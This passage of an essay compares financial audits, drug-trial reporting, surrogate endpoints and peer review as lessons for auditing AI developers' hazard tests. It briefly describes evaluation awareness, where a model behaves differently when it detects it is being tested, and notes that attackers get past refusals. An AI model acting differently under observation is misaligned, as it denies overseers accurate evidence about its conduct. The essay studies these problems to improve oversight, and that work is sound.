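Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng (2021), in *Measuring Audit Quality*, judged audits by the accusations against their auditors. They collected 141 enforcement actions by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American markets, and 153 investor lawsuits that courts had not dismissed. They read every complaint and sorted the allegations into 45 types. The most common, made in 200 cases, was that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence. In 122 cases, the complaint alleged that the auditor lacked independence from the client.

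They then tested whether 14 public measures predicted each of the six most common allegations. Because nobody has a list of audits known to be good, they used as a comparison group companies whose managers had faced legal action but whose auditors had not. Both groups therefore had bad accounts, but they differed in whether anyone blamed the auditor.

In a combined test of all the measures, restatements predicted all six allegations. The share of the auditor's fees that came from auditing predicted five, with fewer allegations where the share was higher. This fits the idea that an auditor who also sells a client other services is less independent. Total accruals predicted all six when tested alone but only one in the combined test, so they added little to the other measures.

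The measures did much better here than against the PCAOB's findings. For the allegation that auditors had not understood a client's internal controls, they raised the rate of correct rankings from 63.1% to 80.5%. One reason may be that people sue over the worst audits, which are easier to recognise than ordinary poor ones. Restatements may also help to cause the accusations they predict, because they are public and lawyers and regulators can use them to decide where to look. Inspectors can find a deficiency in an audit even when the client's accounts were correct, but hardly anyone sues over such an audit. Nearly all the lawsuits ended in settlements, without a court establishing whether the allegations were true.

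### Where the two studies disagree

| Public measure | Inspections | Enforcement actions and lawsuits |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement | Linked to deficiencies in both datasets | More of all six allegations |
| Profit just above zero | Linked to deficiencies in both datasets | Fewer of all six |
| Fees | Audit fee linked to both datasets | Fewer of five where auditing brings in a larger share of fees |
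| One of the largest firms | Fewer PCAOB deficiencies in the working paper | Fewer of three |
| Industry expertise | Not among the three measures linked to both datasets | Mixed |

The findings conflict most clearly on small profits. Rajgopal and colleagues expected more allegations against auditors of companies with small profits, but found fewer. They suggest that these auditors work harder because they see the risk of a lawsuit. Differences between the comparison groups may also explain the conflict. The PCAOB data cover audits of mostly ordinary companies, where a tiny profit is a reason for suspicion. Every company in Rajgopal and colleagues' study was already in legal trouble, and frauds big enough to lead to allegations against the auditor may seldom involve a tiny profit.

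Going-concern warnings show a similar reversal. They were more common among audits that inspectors faulted, but less common among the accused auditors' clients in the legal sample (about 3%, compared with 5% of the comparison group). Both results make sense if a warning protects the auditor from blame, because it could then accompany poor work and still lower the auditor's legal risk.

Firm size was a reasonably good indicator of audit quality in both studies. Large firms have more resources and depend less on any single client. However, the SEC seems less likely to pursue the largest firms, which may explain some of their advantage in the legal data.

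Both studies also support fees as a measure of quality, but they measured different things. An outsider who knows only the size of an audit fee can't tell whether a high one pays for more work or compensates the auditor for taking on a client that is likely to get it sued.

The results for expertise were the least stable. Firms with the largest share of an industry's audit fees in the client's city faced fewer allegations of five types. But firms that met a stricter definition of expertise, which required a clear lead or more than half the market, faced slightly more allegations of three types. Nearly every firm that meets the strict definition also meets the loose one, so dominant firms seem to have had less of an advantage than other leading firms.

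Both definitions rely on market share, which reflects clients' choices and may not reflect audit quality. The number of developers that hire an AI evaluator has the same weakness as a signal of the evaluator's quality.

More direct facts about staff might work better, but investors rarely get them in a form they can compare. The PCAOB found that firms' voluntary reports used different definitions, and one investor group regarded the reports as marketing. In *Firm and Engagement Metrics* (2024), the PCAOB adopted rules that would have made firms publish their staff's experience, workload, training and turnover. A dissenting board member noted in *Statement on the Firm Engagement Metrics Adopting Release* that, by the PCAOB's own account, research on whether training improves audits was mixed. The rules needed SEC approval to take effect, and the SEC's *Notice of Withdrawal of Proposed Rules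 on Firm Reporting* (February 2025) announced that the PCAOB had withdrawn them.

### Deficient audits of correct accounts

These comparisons treat the inspectors as right, which many auditors dispute. According to *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, the profession regards the inspections as largely ineffective, and academic studies have generally found little evidence that the inspections improve American audits.

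Inspections and public corrections of financial statements can suggest different conclusions about audit quality. The PCAOB (2024) reported deficiencies in about 40% of the audits it reviewed in 2022, up from 34% in 2021 and 29% in 2020, and its chair called a later rate of 46% "unacceptably high". *The State of Audit Quality* (Doxey, Mathews and colleagues, 2025) contrasts that rate with how rarely companies have to correct a material error, and concludes that audit opinions are extraordinarily accurate. Since 2007, the rate of corrections has been low compared with the 5% that auditors commonly treat as acceptable risk. Investors' losses around these corrections come to about 0.025% of the market's value a year.

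The Center for Audit Quality, which represents auditors, counted inspection deficiencies and material restatements for the same audits. Its figures, given in an article from NACD, an association of company directors, cover 4,668 inspected audits by the largest firms from 2009 to 2022. Inspectors found 1,451 of them deficient (31%), but only 37 of the 4,668 led to a material restatement. At most, about 2.5% of the deficient audits led to one.

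The article's claim that inspections confirmed the auditors' opinions 99% of the time is overstated. Inspections rarely uncover restatements, according to the article, so the lack of a restatement after an inspection doesn't mean that someone rechecked the accounts and found them correct. Some errors never come to light, and managers and auditors who find one have reasons to keep quiet.

Both rates can be accurate because they measure different things. The low restatement rate shows that most accounts are right, and the high deficiency rate shows that many auditors did too little work to know that. The low restatement rate can reassure an investor who wants to know whether this year's accounts are correct, but the deficiency rate matters more to one who wants to know whether the auditor would have caught a fraud. Readers of AI hazard tests are closer to the second investor. As long as most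 models are harmless, a poor test will usually give the right result, and its quality will start to matter when a dangerous model is tested.

### The sudden improvement of 2026

On 13 August 2026 the PCAOB published its latest reports on the Big Four, which audit about 80% of the American stock market by value. Their combined deficiency rate was 26% in the 2022 and 2023 inspections, 20% in 2024 and 8% in 2025. Ernst & Young's rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%.

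A critic made the case for suspicion in *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026), on Columbia Law School's Blue Sky Blog. If nothing had changed, a one-year fall as large as the Big Four's would happen by chance about once in 14,000 times. The earlier trend would have led to a rate of 14 to 17%. Meanwhile, the SEC had replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members and cut its budget and staff, and a law firm was telling clients there had never been a better time to challenge inspectors' findings.

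The dates of the reports also looked odd. The previous year's four reports all carried the same date, but the new ones were spread over nine weeks. The critic suspects that some firms persuaded the board to remove findings that its staff had proposed. He concedes that this is speculation and that the law may forbid the PCAOB and the SEC from explaining themselves. The firms had been improving for two years, so some of the fall is probably real.

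The statistics can rule out chance as the reason the published deficiency rate fell, but they can't show whether audits improved or inspectors became more lenient. Suppose that 25% of Big Four audits were deficient in both years. If inspectors reported four in five of the deficient audits in the first year, the published rate would be 20%. If they reported only one in three in the second year, the rate would fall to about 8%, although the audits were no better. A clean result would also be less reassuring, because about 18% of the audits that passed in the second year would be deficient, compared with about 6% in the first.

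The firms' clients could help settle the matter. The rules let an auditor tell a client's audit committee, the directors who oversee the audit, what the inspectors' draft report contained. A committee could then ask which findings were removed before publication and why. Investors can't ask this, and a survey the PCAOB cites found that most of the institutional investors interviewed had not heard of the inspection reports.

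### Inspections that auditors see coming

An important strength of PCAOB inspections is that audit teams can't prepare specially for them, because they can't predict them. In a survey of 107 partners at large firms, cited in Aobdia's working paper, the partners said they could not predict which of their audits the PCAOB would choose, or when.

In *Do Audit Firms' Internal Inspection Programs Have Teeth?*, Aobdia and Petacchi found that internal inspections, by contrast, are predictable to partners, who can anticipate both when their own firm will inspect them and which audit it will pick. The published version, *The Effect of Audit Firm Internal Inspections on Auditor Effort*, reports that teams put extra effort into the audit they expect the firm to inspect, which makes a good rating more likely. Effort returns to its earlier level after a good rating, but after a bad one the team works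 harder on that client's later audits.

The inspections still did some good, since there was some evidence that clients' accounts improved in the inspected year. But a good rating describes an audit on which the team made a special effort, so it is weaker evidence about the rest of the team's work. That special effort also complicates Aobdia's main study, which used internal inspections as one of its two benchmarks. If a public measure didn't match the inspection results, it may have been tracking the team's normal work more closely than the inspections did.

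An AI developer that knows which tests an outside evaluator will examine, and when, can prepare those tests and leave the others as they were. This is the human version of evaluation awareness, in which a model behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### Changing who pays the auditor

Most company auditors work for the clients they judge. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows how much this arrangement can matter.

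Gujarat required highly polluting factories to hire private auditors, who measured the factories' emissions and reported to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 factories under a new system for two years. They assigned auditors to these factories at random and paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central fund. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories, a procedure called a back-check. In the second year, auditors also earned more for accurate readings.

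Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke. Back-checks found that 59% actually did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit.

On these figures, a clean report was weak evidence that a factory complied. If auditors never falsely accused a factory that complied, clean reports went to all of the 41% that complied and to most of the 59% that did not (52% of all factories). The likelihood ratio was therefore only about 1.1, and a clean report raised the chance that a factory complied from 41% to 44%.

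Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied. If the improvement applied evenly to particulates, a clean report would raise the chance of compliance from 41% to about 80%. The difference held when Duflo and colleagues compared the same auditing firms under both systems, so neither expertise nor reputation can explain it. An outsider who judged the firms by their staff would have given the honest and dishonest reports equal weight.

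Factories also responded to the new system, reducing their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, or roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from random assignment, central payment or back-checks. The auditors were also measuring something an engineer could measure again. A listed company's auditor makes more judgements, and faces lawsuits and PCAOB inspections that might restrain it even though the client pays. The effect may differ in size in other fields, but the experiment is strong evidence that the same auditors report differently when someone other than the client pays and checks them.

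### Audits of AI developers

Several groups want similar audits for AI. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, and colleagues made the most detailed proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Outside auditors with deep access to private information would verify developers' safety and security claims and judge their systems and practices against standards. *Frontier AI Auditing* defines four levels of assurance, from time-limited examinations of particular systems to continuous checks designed to work even if the developer is trying to deceive the auditors. Brundage and colleagues recommend the lowest level as a baseline for all frontier developers and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

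Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

Outsiders cannot tell from an audit requirement alone whether the audits are good. American investors had audit opinions long before 2002, but researchers could not measure how little the public signs revealed about audit quality until the PCAOB began inspecting auditors' files. If nobody inspects the AI auditors' files, the public will have to take one more confidential judgement on trust. The Gujarat results suggest that inspectors should repeat a random sample of the auditors' tests. An annual audit with a known date and scope would also encourage the kind of preparation that Aobdia and Petacchi found.

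Payment is harder to reform. Some AI evaluators, such as METR and SecureBio, already refuse developers' money or disclose it, but a central fund that assigned evaluators at random would go further. It would need a pool of interchangeable evaluators, and few organisations can currently test a frontier model well. The advantage of size may also not carry over to AI auditing. A large accounting firm can withstand losing a client because it has hundreds of others, whereas an AI auditor will have only a handful of possible clients, however large it grows.

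Restatements, the best public measure in both studies, are roughly equivalent to AI developers' corrections of their published claims. Anthropic, for example, withdrew some of its first claims about what its models had believed during the 2026 hacking incidents. But American companies must correct a material error in their accounts once they know of it, while AI developers can mostly choose whether to correct a published test result. As with disclosed incidents, more corrections may therefore mean only that a developer looks harder for its mistakes. Corrections could become a useful warning sign only if the law required them.

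Financial auditing also has settled standards, which AI mostly lacks. A PCAOB inspector checks whether an audit team did the work that the rules require, and inspectors and firms still often disagree. An AI auditor has no agreed rule for how much elicitation is enough or how many experts a biology test needs. If auditors check only whether a developer followed its own written policy, a developer with a weak policy will pass more easily.

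There would also be far fewer AI audits to learn from. With 4,668 inspected audits, the 31% deficiency rate has a statistical margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points. If ten AI developers had one audit each and an inspector found one deficient, the true rate could be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. Learning which public signs predict a deficient audit would take decades of annual audits, and the methods would change long before then.

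Investors can also sue company auditors, which gives auditors a reason to work carefully. These lawsuits supplied half the evidence that Rajgopal and colleagues used. People harmed by a dangerous AI model may never have read the audit or hired the auditor, which could make it hard to hold the auditor responsible. Stronger liability would help, but the going-concern results suggest that some auditors would respond by writing more warnings and testing less.

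## Drug trials: the published record checked against regulators' files

Unlike audits, drug trials can happen without outsiders knowing about them. A company that wants to sell a new medicine must report its trials to the regulator, but doctors mostly see only those published in medical journals. Researchers have compared the two records for the same drugs, which shows what journal readers were missing.

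### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

Before a drug trial starts, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) receives a plan that names the method of analysis and the primary outcome, the one result that will decide whether the drug worked. The company later submits its raw data, and the FDA's statisticians check the analysis. This makes it hard for a company to hide a failed trial from the FDA or to switch to a more favorable outcome afterwards.

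Turner, Matthews and colleagues (2008), in *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy*, compared journal articles on 12 antidepressants with the FDA's reviews, which covered 74 trials with 12,564 patients. For each trial, the researchers searched for a matching article and wrote to the manufacturer if they found none.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Article presents trial as positive | Article presents trial as not positive | No article |
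|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Negative or questionable | 36 | 11 | 3 | 22 |
| Total | 74 | 48 | 3 | 23 |

The FDA judged 51% of the trials positive. The published articles presented 48 of 51 trials, or 94%, as successes. In 11 of those 48, the drug had failed on the trial's primary outcome, but the article highlighted another result that looked better. Nine of the 11 articles omitted the failed outcome.

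The articles also made the drugs look stronger. Effect size is the difference between drug and placebo divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much patients vary. The average was 0.31 in the FDA's data and 0.41 in the journals, an increase of about a third. For individual drugs, the increase ranged from 11% to 69%. The published trials averaged 0.37 in the FDA's data, so the absence of the unpublished trials seems to account for roughly 0.06 of the increase, and the way the articles reported their results for the other 0.04.

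When Turner and colleagues pooled the FDA's data, all 12 drugs still beat placebo, but by less than the journal articles had reported. They could not tell whether companies had held back the unpublished trials or journals had rejected them.

A positive article was fairly good evidence about its own trial. Such articles existed for 97% of the trials the FDA judged positive and 31% of the others, a likelihood ratio of about 3.2, so reading one raised the chance that the FDA had judged the trial positive from 51% to 77%. The absence of an article was much stronger evidence, but only for someone who knew about the trial. Of the 23 unpublished trials, one was positive, so a missing article lowered the chance to 4%, close to the harsh conclusion that the theory of silence supports.

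Readers could hardly have spotted the gap from the articles. The unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients against 153. Statisticians often look for missing trials with a funnel plot, which plots each trial's result against its size and tends to look lopsided if small, disappointing trials are absent. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that funnel plots of the published data on the same 12 drugs showed no sign of lopsidedness.

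Most of the 48 positive articles agreed with the FDA about their trials, so this problem differs from a wrong answer key or a careless audit. Qualified researchers had run those trials on randomly assigned patients, and respected journals had published the results. A reader could have checked each of the 37 accurate articles, found no errors, and still overestimated the drugs.

Hazard tests can have the same problem, except that a developer benefits from publishing low scores. Suppose a model's score on a weapons test averages 50 across prompting methods, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A developer that tries five methods and publishes the lowest score will report about 38 on average, even if every test is competently run and honestly scored. The highest score would average about 62, which is probably closer to what a determined attacker could get.

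### What a public register adds

A trial register lets outsiders find out about trials that never reach a journal, because researchers enter each trial in a public database before they have results and state what they plan to measure. The American register, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. In 2004 a group of leading medical editors said they would publish only trials registered in advance, and a 2007 law made registration compulsory for many American trials.

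The 74 antidepressant trials show how useful a register can be even if it contains no results. A reader who knew that 74 trials existed, and assumed that all 23 missing ones had failed, would have counted 48 successes in 74, or 65%. That closes about two thirds of the gap between the journals' 94% and the FDA's 51%. The rest of the gap comes from articles that switched outcomes. If the register had also listed each trial's primary outcome, the reader could have identified those 11 articles too and counted 37 successes in 74, or 50%.

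*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA approved between 2008 and 2013.

| | 12 older drugs | 4 newer drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 74 | 30 |
| Median patients per trial | 148 | 440 |
| Non-positive trials that journals reported accurately | 11% | 47% |
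| Effect size in FDA data | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| Effect size in journals | 0.41 | 0.29 |

The FDA judged 15 of the newer trials positive, and journals reported all 15 accurately. Of the other 15, journals reported seven as failures and never published six. The remaining two appeared only in a joint article that used a different analysis to reach a positive result. The inflation in effect size fell from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved, but those doses had done well in trials, so companies had less to hide about them.

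The paper's list of trials suggests that registration made publication more likely. All 22 trials with a registry number were published in some form, including the two in the misleading joint article, compared with only two of the eight without a number. This can't prove that registration caused publication, because the unregistered trials may have been older, and five of the six that were never published tested a single drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues also acknowledge that lawsuits and bad publicity were pushing companies towards openness in those years.

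Enforcement has been weak. By 2022, companies and universities that broke US reporting rules had accumulated more than $5 billion in potential fines that the government had not collected, and many journals still accepted trials that researchers had registered late or not at all.

### Tamiflu and the full study reports

A register shows that a trial exists, but an outsider may need far more detail to judge what happened in it. Reviewers of Tamiflu, Roche's brand of the influenza drug oseltamivir, spent four years trying to get that detail.

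Before the 2009 influenza pandemic, the United States had stockpiled nearly $1.5 billion worth of Tamiflu. Its health department said the drug would reduce hospital admissions and save lives, and European and Australian regulators said it would reduce complications. Doshi, Jefferson and Del Mar (2012), in *The Imperative to Share Clinical Study Reports*, traced most of these claims to a 2003 paper that pooled ten of Roche's own trials. Only two of the ten had appeared in peer-reviewed journals, according to *Reporting bias in medical research*. The FDA, which knew about the same trials, had concluded that they did not show that Tamiflu reduced complications, and it made Roche say so on the label.

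That label was a good public signal. Anyone could have noticed that the agency that examined the trials claimed less for the drug than the health department buying it.

Doshi and his co-authors were updating a review for Cochrane, an international organisation that pools medical evidence. They decided to switch from journal articles to clinical study reports, which companies write for regulators. Each report runs to hundreds or thousands of pages and includes the trial's plan, analysis methods and detailed tables. *Access to regulatory data from the European Medicines Agency* describes a German comparison in which study reports gave complete information on 90% of the items assessors needed, and journal articles on 46%.

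In December 2009 Roche publicly promised to release the full reports on the ten trials within days, but it then supplied only part of them, about 3,200 pages. Its reasons for withholding the rest kept changing. It said that another research group was doing a similar analysis, that some of the reviewers lacked independence, that the reviewers already had all the detail they needed, and that assessing medicines was the regulators' job. It had also offered access under a contract that would have kept both the data and the contract secret, but the reviewers refused to sign it.

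In 2011, a freedom-of-information request to the European Medicines Agency (EMA) produced tens of thousands more pages. It also showed that the EMA did not have full reports on at least 15 Tamiflu trials, apparently because it had never asked for them. Outsiders who were reassured by the EMA's assessment had probably assumed it had seen all the reports in full. The reviewers received the complete reports in late 2013, after a campaign they ran with the *BMJ*, a medical journal, according to MDedge's *New data question oseltamivir's influenza efficacy, safety*.

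*Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014) included 20 Tamiflu trials with 9,623 participants in its formal analysis. The table gives the main results for adults.

| Outcome | Effect of Tamiflu |
|---|---|
| Time until symptoms first eased | 6.3 days instead of 7 |
| Hospital admissions | No significant difference |
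| Pneumonia, without laboratory or X-ray confirmation | 1 fewer case per 100 patients |
| Nausea | 1 more case per 28 patients |
| Vomiting | 1 more case per 22 patients |
| Influenza symptoms, when taken for prevention | 1 fewer case per 33 people |
| Psychiatric problems, when taken for prevention | 1 more case per 94 people |

The drug still shortened the illness by most of a day, but the evidence no longer supported the larger claims. Even the pneumonia result was doubtful, because the drug made no significant difference in the five trials that recorded pneumonia in more detail. The study reports also recorded serious adverse events in trials whose journal articles had mentioned none.

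Roche said in *Cochrane Acute Respiratory Infections Group's analysis is flawed in assessment of Tamiflu* (2014) that it "fundamentally disagrees" with the review's conclusions. It called the methods unclear and the reviewers inexperienced with such data. It also pointed to the decisions of 100 regulators and to evidence from ordinary use. That October, Roche accused the reviewers of "basic errors", according to CEBM's *Roche feedback on "Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza"* (2014).

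Roche had a point about hospital admissions, because the review could not rule out a small benefit. Few people in the trials went to hospital, and the estimate was compatible with a change of nearly one percentage point in either direction. But later work has not found a benefit. I.M. Matters' *Oseltamivir didn't reduce hospitalization risk from influenza, did have adverse effects* (2023) reports an analysis of 15 trials and 6,295 infected patients that again found no significant reduction in admissions. CIDRAP's *Experts say recent network meta-analysis won't change flu antiviral practices* explains that some specialists still recommend antiviral drugs for influenza, partly because of observational studies. Those studies compare patients who got a drug with patients who did not, and the two groups may differ in other ways.

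The 100 regulators' approval of the drug for treating influenza is weaker support than it sounds, because they were judging the same company's trials and at least one had incomplete reports. Their approval is also compatible with the review, which found that the drug shortens symptoms.

### What regulators publish now

The European Medicines Agency began publishing clinical study reports itself in October 2016, under Policy 0070. According to its *Clinical data publication*, each package includes the company's summaries, the study reports, the trial plans and the statistical methods. The policy also covers failed and withdrawn applications, without which the collection would repeat the journals' bias.

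Companies may propose redactions, but they have to justify any that protect commercial information, and the EMA reviews each proposal. The agency generally does not consider clinical data commercially confidential. A labelled box marks each redaction, so readers can tell whether it protects a patient or a business. When an AI developer removes a passage from its own model report, usually no outside body reviews the decision.

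The EMA suspended publication under the policy in 2018, according to Citeline's *EMA Looks For Efficiencies For Companies Ahead Of Relaunching Clinical Data Transparency*, and later made an exception for COVID-19 medicines. It resumed with new active substances that its expert committee had assessed from September 2023 onwards, and widened the scope in May 2025. In 2025 it published 2.4 million pages from 92 applications, according to the annexes to its annual report (European Medicines Agency, 2026). That is about 26,000 pages per application, which would take a long time to read.

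Outsiders have to request the documents that the policy leaves out, such as those from most applications before 2015. The EMA refused only 14 requests in 2025, but 421 were waiting for staff to start on them. Nearly half of the year's requests came from the pharmaceutical industry. Some of those companies were presumably reading about their competitors, so AI developers have some reason to worry that rivals would study their disclosures. But drug companies have continued to develop medicines under these rules.

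### Registering hazard tests

AI evaluation has a few partial equivalents of a drug trial register. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome of their laboratory trial before they had results, and Anthropic let METR announce that a review was under way. Each of these disclosures covers a single exercise. To know what is missing from a model report, an outsider needs a list of all the hazard tests the developer planned for that model.

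Such a list could be safe to publish. Each entry might give the threat, the model version, the number of questions, the marking rule and the score that would count as dangerous, with a date that someone other than the developer can confirm. The developer could add a hash of the question set, the kind of one-way code that Bricman proposed for answers, so that outsiders could detect any later change to the questions. Readers could then compare the list with the model report, just as they can compare a trial register with journal articles.

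A register of AI safety tests would be easier to cheat than a register of drug trials. A drug company can't easily recruit several hundred patients in secret, but an AI developer can run a question set in an afternoon, see the score, and then decide whether to register the test as if it hadn't been run yet. Registration would therefore work best for uplift trials and outside evaluations, which take weeks and involve people who don't work for the developer. Models also change during development, so a developer may have a good reason to drop a test, such as having abandoned the version it was meant for. The register would need a place to record such reasons, or honest developers would look as if they were hiding something.

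The harder problem is making developers register their tests. The FDA can refuse to approve a drug, and an editor can refuse a paper, but an AI developer can release a model without registering any tests. A law could require registration, though the uncollected fines for drug trials show that a legal duty may not be enough.

### Surrogate endpoints and the CAST trial

Even a complete record of tests will mislead if the tests measure the wrong thing. In *When Can Intermediate Outcomes Be Used as Surrogate Outcomes?*, DeMets, Psaty and Fleming describe the outcome medical researchers care about as how a patient "feels, functions, or survives". Measuring this may take thousands of patients and many years, so researchers often use a surrogate endpoint, a quicker measurement that stands in for the real outcome. For example, they may measure blood pressure instead of counting strokes.

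It is not enough that the surrogate predicts the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice set a stricter condition in *Surrogate endpoints in clinical trials* (1989): a test of whether a treatment affects the surrogate must also be a valid test of whether it affects the real outcome. In practice this means that the surrogate has to capture the treatment's whole effect. Once a doctor knows a patient's blood pressure, learning which pill the patient took should add nothing to the forecast of a stroke. If Z is the treatment, S the surrogate and T the true outcome, then

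P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S)

A drug that lowers blood pressure but also damages the heart fails this condition, because two patients with the same blood pressure face different risks depending on whether they took the drug. *Reporting of surrogate endpoints in randomised controlled trial reports (CONSORT-Surrogate)*, a reporting guideline, calls the criteria conceptually important but of limited use in practice. Checking them requires data on the real outcome, which researchers use surrogates to avoid collecting.

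The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the best-known case of a surrogate endpoint that failed. People who survive a heart attack often have extra heartbeats, and those who do are more likely to die suddenly. It seemed reasonable to expect that drugs that suppressed the extra beats would save lives, and CAST tested three of them.

The researchers first tested whether a drug suppressed each patient's extra heartbeats. By March 1989 they had recruited 2,309 people, and the drugs had suppressed the extra beats in 1,727 of them (75%). Only those patients entered the main comparison, where they were randomly assigned to the active drug or a placebo. Judging by the surrogate measure, all of them could be expected to benefit from the drug.

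The trial's *Preliminary report* (1989) shows that after an average of ten months, 56 of the 730 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (7.7%), compared with 22 of the 725 on placebo (3.0%). The researchers stopped giving both drugs. The final death count was slightly higher, and the Heart Rhythm Society's *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, 1989* breaks it down by cause.

| Cause of death | Active drug (755 patients) | Placebo (743 patients) |
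|---|---|---|
| Irregular heartbeat | 43 | 16 |
| Other heart problems | 17 | 5 |
| Causes outside the heart | 3 | 5 |
| Total | 63 (8.3%) | 26 (3.5%) |

The drugs killed about one extra patient for every 21 who took them, mostly through the kind of death they were supposed to prevent. Non-fatal problems such as fainting and new heart attacks were equally common in both groups, so doctors would have had little warning from their own patients. The trial continued with the third drug, moricizine, but the researchers stopped that part early too. Moricizine had caused excess deaths in the first two weeks and showed little prospect of long-term benefit, according to *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1992).

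The extra heartbeats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs also affected the heart in another way, through a mechanism the researchers could not identify, and measuring the extra beats did not reveal this effect.

For the same reason, a surrogate that works for one class of drugs may fail for another. Statins lower cholesterol and prevent heart attacks, so cholesterol is a useful guide to how well a statin works. The review *Surrogate Biomarkers in Gene Therapy for Orphan Diseases* notes that hormone therapy after menopause also improved women's cholesterol but led to more heart attacks, and that fluoride made bones denser but caused more fractures. Each drug also affects the outcome in its own ways that bypass the surrogate, so evidence that a surrogate works applies to a particular kind of treatment.

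### Question-set scores as a surrogate for danger

A model's score on a set of weapons questions is also a surrogate for how much the model would help actual attackers. Nobody can test that directly, and even laboratory trials only approximate it. Across models, the score and the danger probably rise together, because stronger models are better at most things. But that correlation doesn't show that lowering a model's score would make it less dangerous, just as the correlation between extra heartbeats and sudden death didn't show that suppressing the heartbeats would prevent deaths.

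Under Prentice's condition, a more useful question is whether it matters how developers produced two models with the same score. It probably does. One developer can raise its model's score by training it on practice questions that resemble the test, without making it much more helpful in a laboratory. Another can give its model better image reading and the ability to work alone for hours. A novice with a failed experiment might find the second model far more useful, even though both score the same on a written exam.

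The comparison with CAST is closest when a developer tries to make a model safer and uses the score to check whether the attempt worked. Suppose a developer removes weapons-related text from the training data, and the model's score on a four-option test falls from 65% to 25%, the score expected from guessing. The treatment has completely suppressed the surrogate. The model may be much safer, but much of the danger remains if an attacker can look up the missing facts and the model can still reason about why a procedure failed. Training a model to refuse weapons questions raises the same doubt, since some attackers will get past the refusals.

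This also limits Ho and Berg's argument that a low benchmark score is reassuring. Prentice's condition would justify that inference, but it holds only if the questions capture every way the model could help an attacker. That assumption was more plausible for chatbots that only answered questions than it is for agents that can search, run software and correct their own mistakes.

To validate a score, researchers would need laboratory results for several models with different scores, and would need to repeat the work when developers change how they build models. The Active Site trial and the Los Alamos pilot compared people with AI help to people without it. They did not compare a high-scoring model with a low-scoring one, so they cannot show how much more dangerous a model is when its score is ten points higher.

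## Peer review and replication: which public signs predict that a finding holds up

Most research is never examined by a regulator or inspector who can open its files. Before publishing a paper, a journal or conference asks a few specialists to read it, which is called peer review. Occasionally someone repeats the study later. In the past decade or so, organised projects have repeated the studies behind hundreds of published findings, so we can now check whether prestigious journals, eminent authors or strong statistics predicted which findings would hold up.

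### What reviewers check

Reviewers mostly judge the written paper. In 2014, NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, asked its reviewers whether each paper was technically sound, clear, original and significant. Cortes and Lawrence, who ran the process that year, describe it in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021). At least three reviewers read each paper, and most reviewers had four papers. Reviewers also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. A score of 3 meant that the reviewer was "fairly confident", but its description on the form included the sentence "Mathematics and other details were not carefully checked."

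Peer reviewers seldom repeat the work they review, and often they couldn't. SCORE, a research programme funded by the American defence research agency DARPA, found data available for only 24% of 600 social science papers, according to the Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026). Reviewers can catch a conclusion that doesn't follow from the reported results, but they will often miss wrong results. For instance, *Nature*'s reviewers could hardly have checked all 2,500 answers in Humanity's Last Exam.

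### Two committees for the same papers

In 2014, Cortes and Lawrence randomly chose about 10% of the papers submitted to NeurIPS and sent each one to two separate committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) describes a larger version from 2021, in which the committees did not know that their papers had been duplicated.

| | 2014 | 2021 |
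|---|---|---|
| Papers judged twice | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees disagreed | 26% | 23% |
| Disagreement expected if both had chosen at random | 38% | 35% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | about 50% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 18% | 15% |

Acceptance carries some information. In 2021, one committee accepted 49% of the papers that the other accepted and 15% of those the other rejected, a likelihood ratio of about 3.3. But this ratio measures only how well one committee's opinion predicts the other's, not whether either was right.

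When one committee chose a paper for a talk or other prominent slot, the other committee accepted it in any form in 28 of 54 cases (52%), hardly more often than for accepted papers in general. The committees agreed even less about possible harm. One flagged 23 papers for ethical review and the other flagged 22, but only three papers were on both lists.

Reviewers often disagree at journals as well as at NeurIPS. *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews* (Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel, 2010) combined 48 studies covering 19,443 manuscripts. It measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when reviewers agree no more than chance would predict and 1 when they always agree. The average was 0.17. The NeurIPS committees had a kappa of about 0.31 in 2014 and 0.35 in 2021. Committees should agree more than single reviewers do, because each committee pools several opinions.

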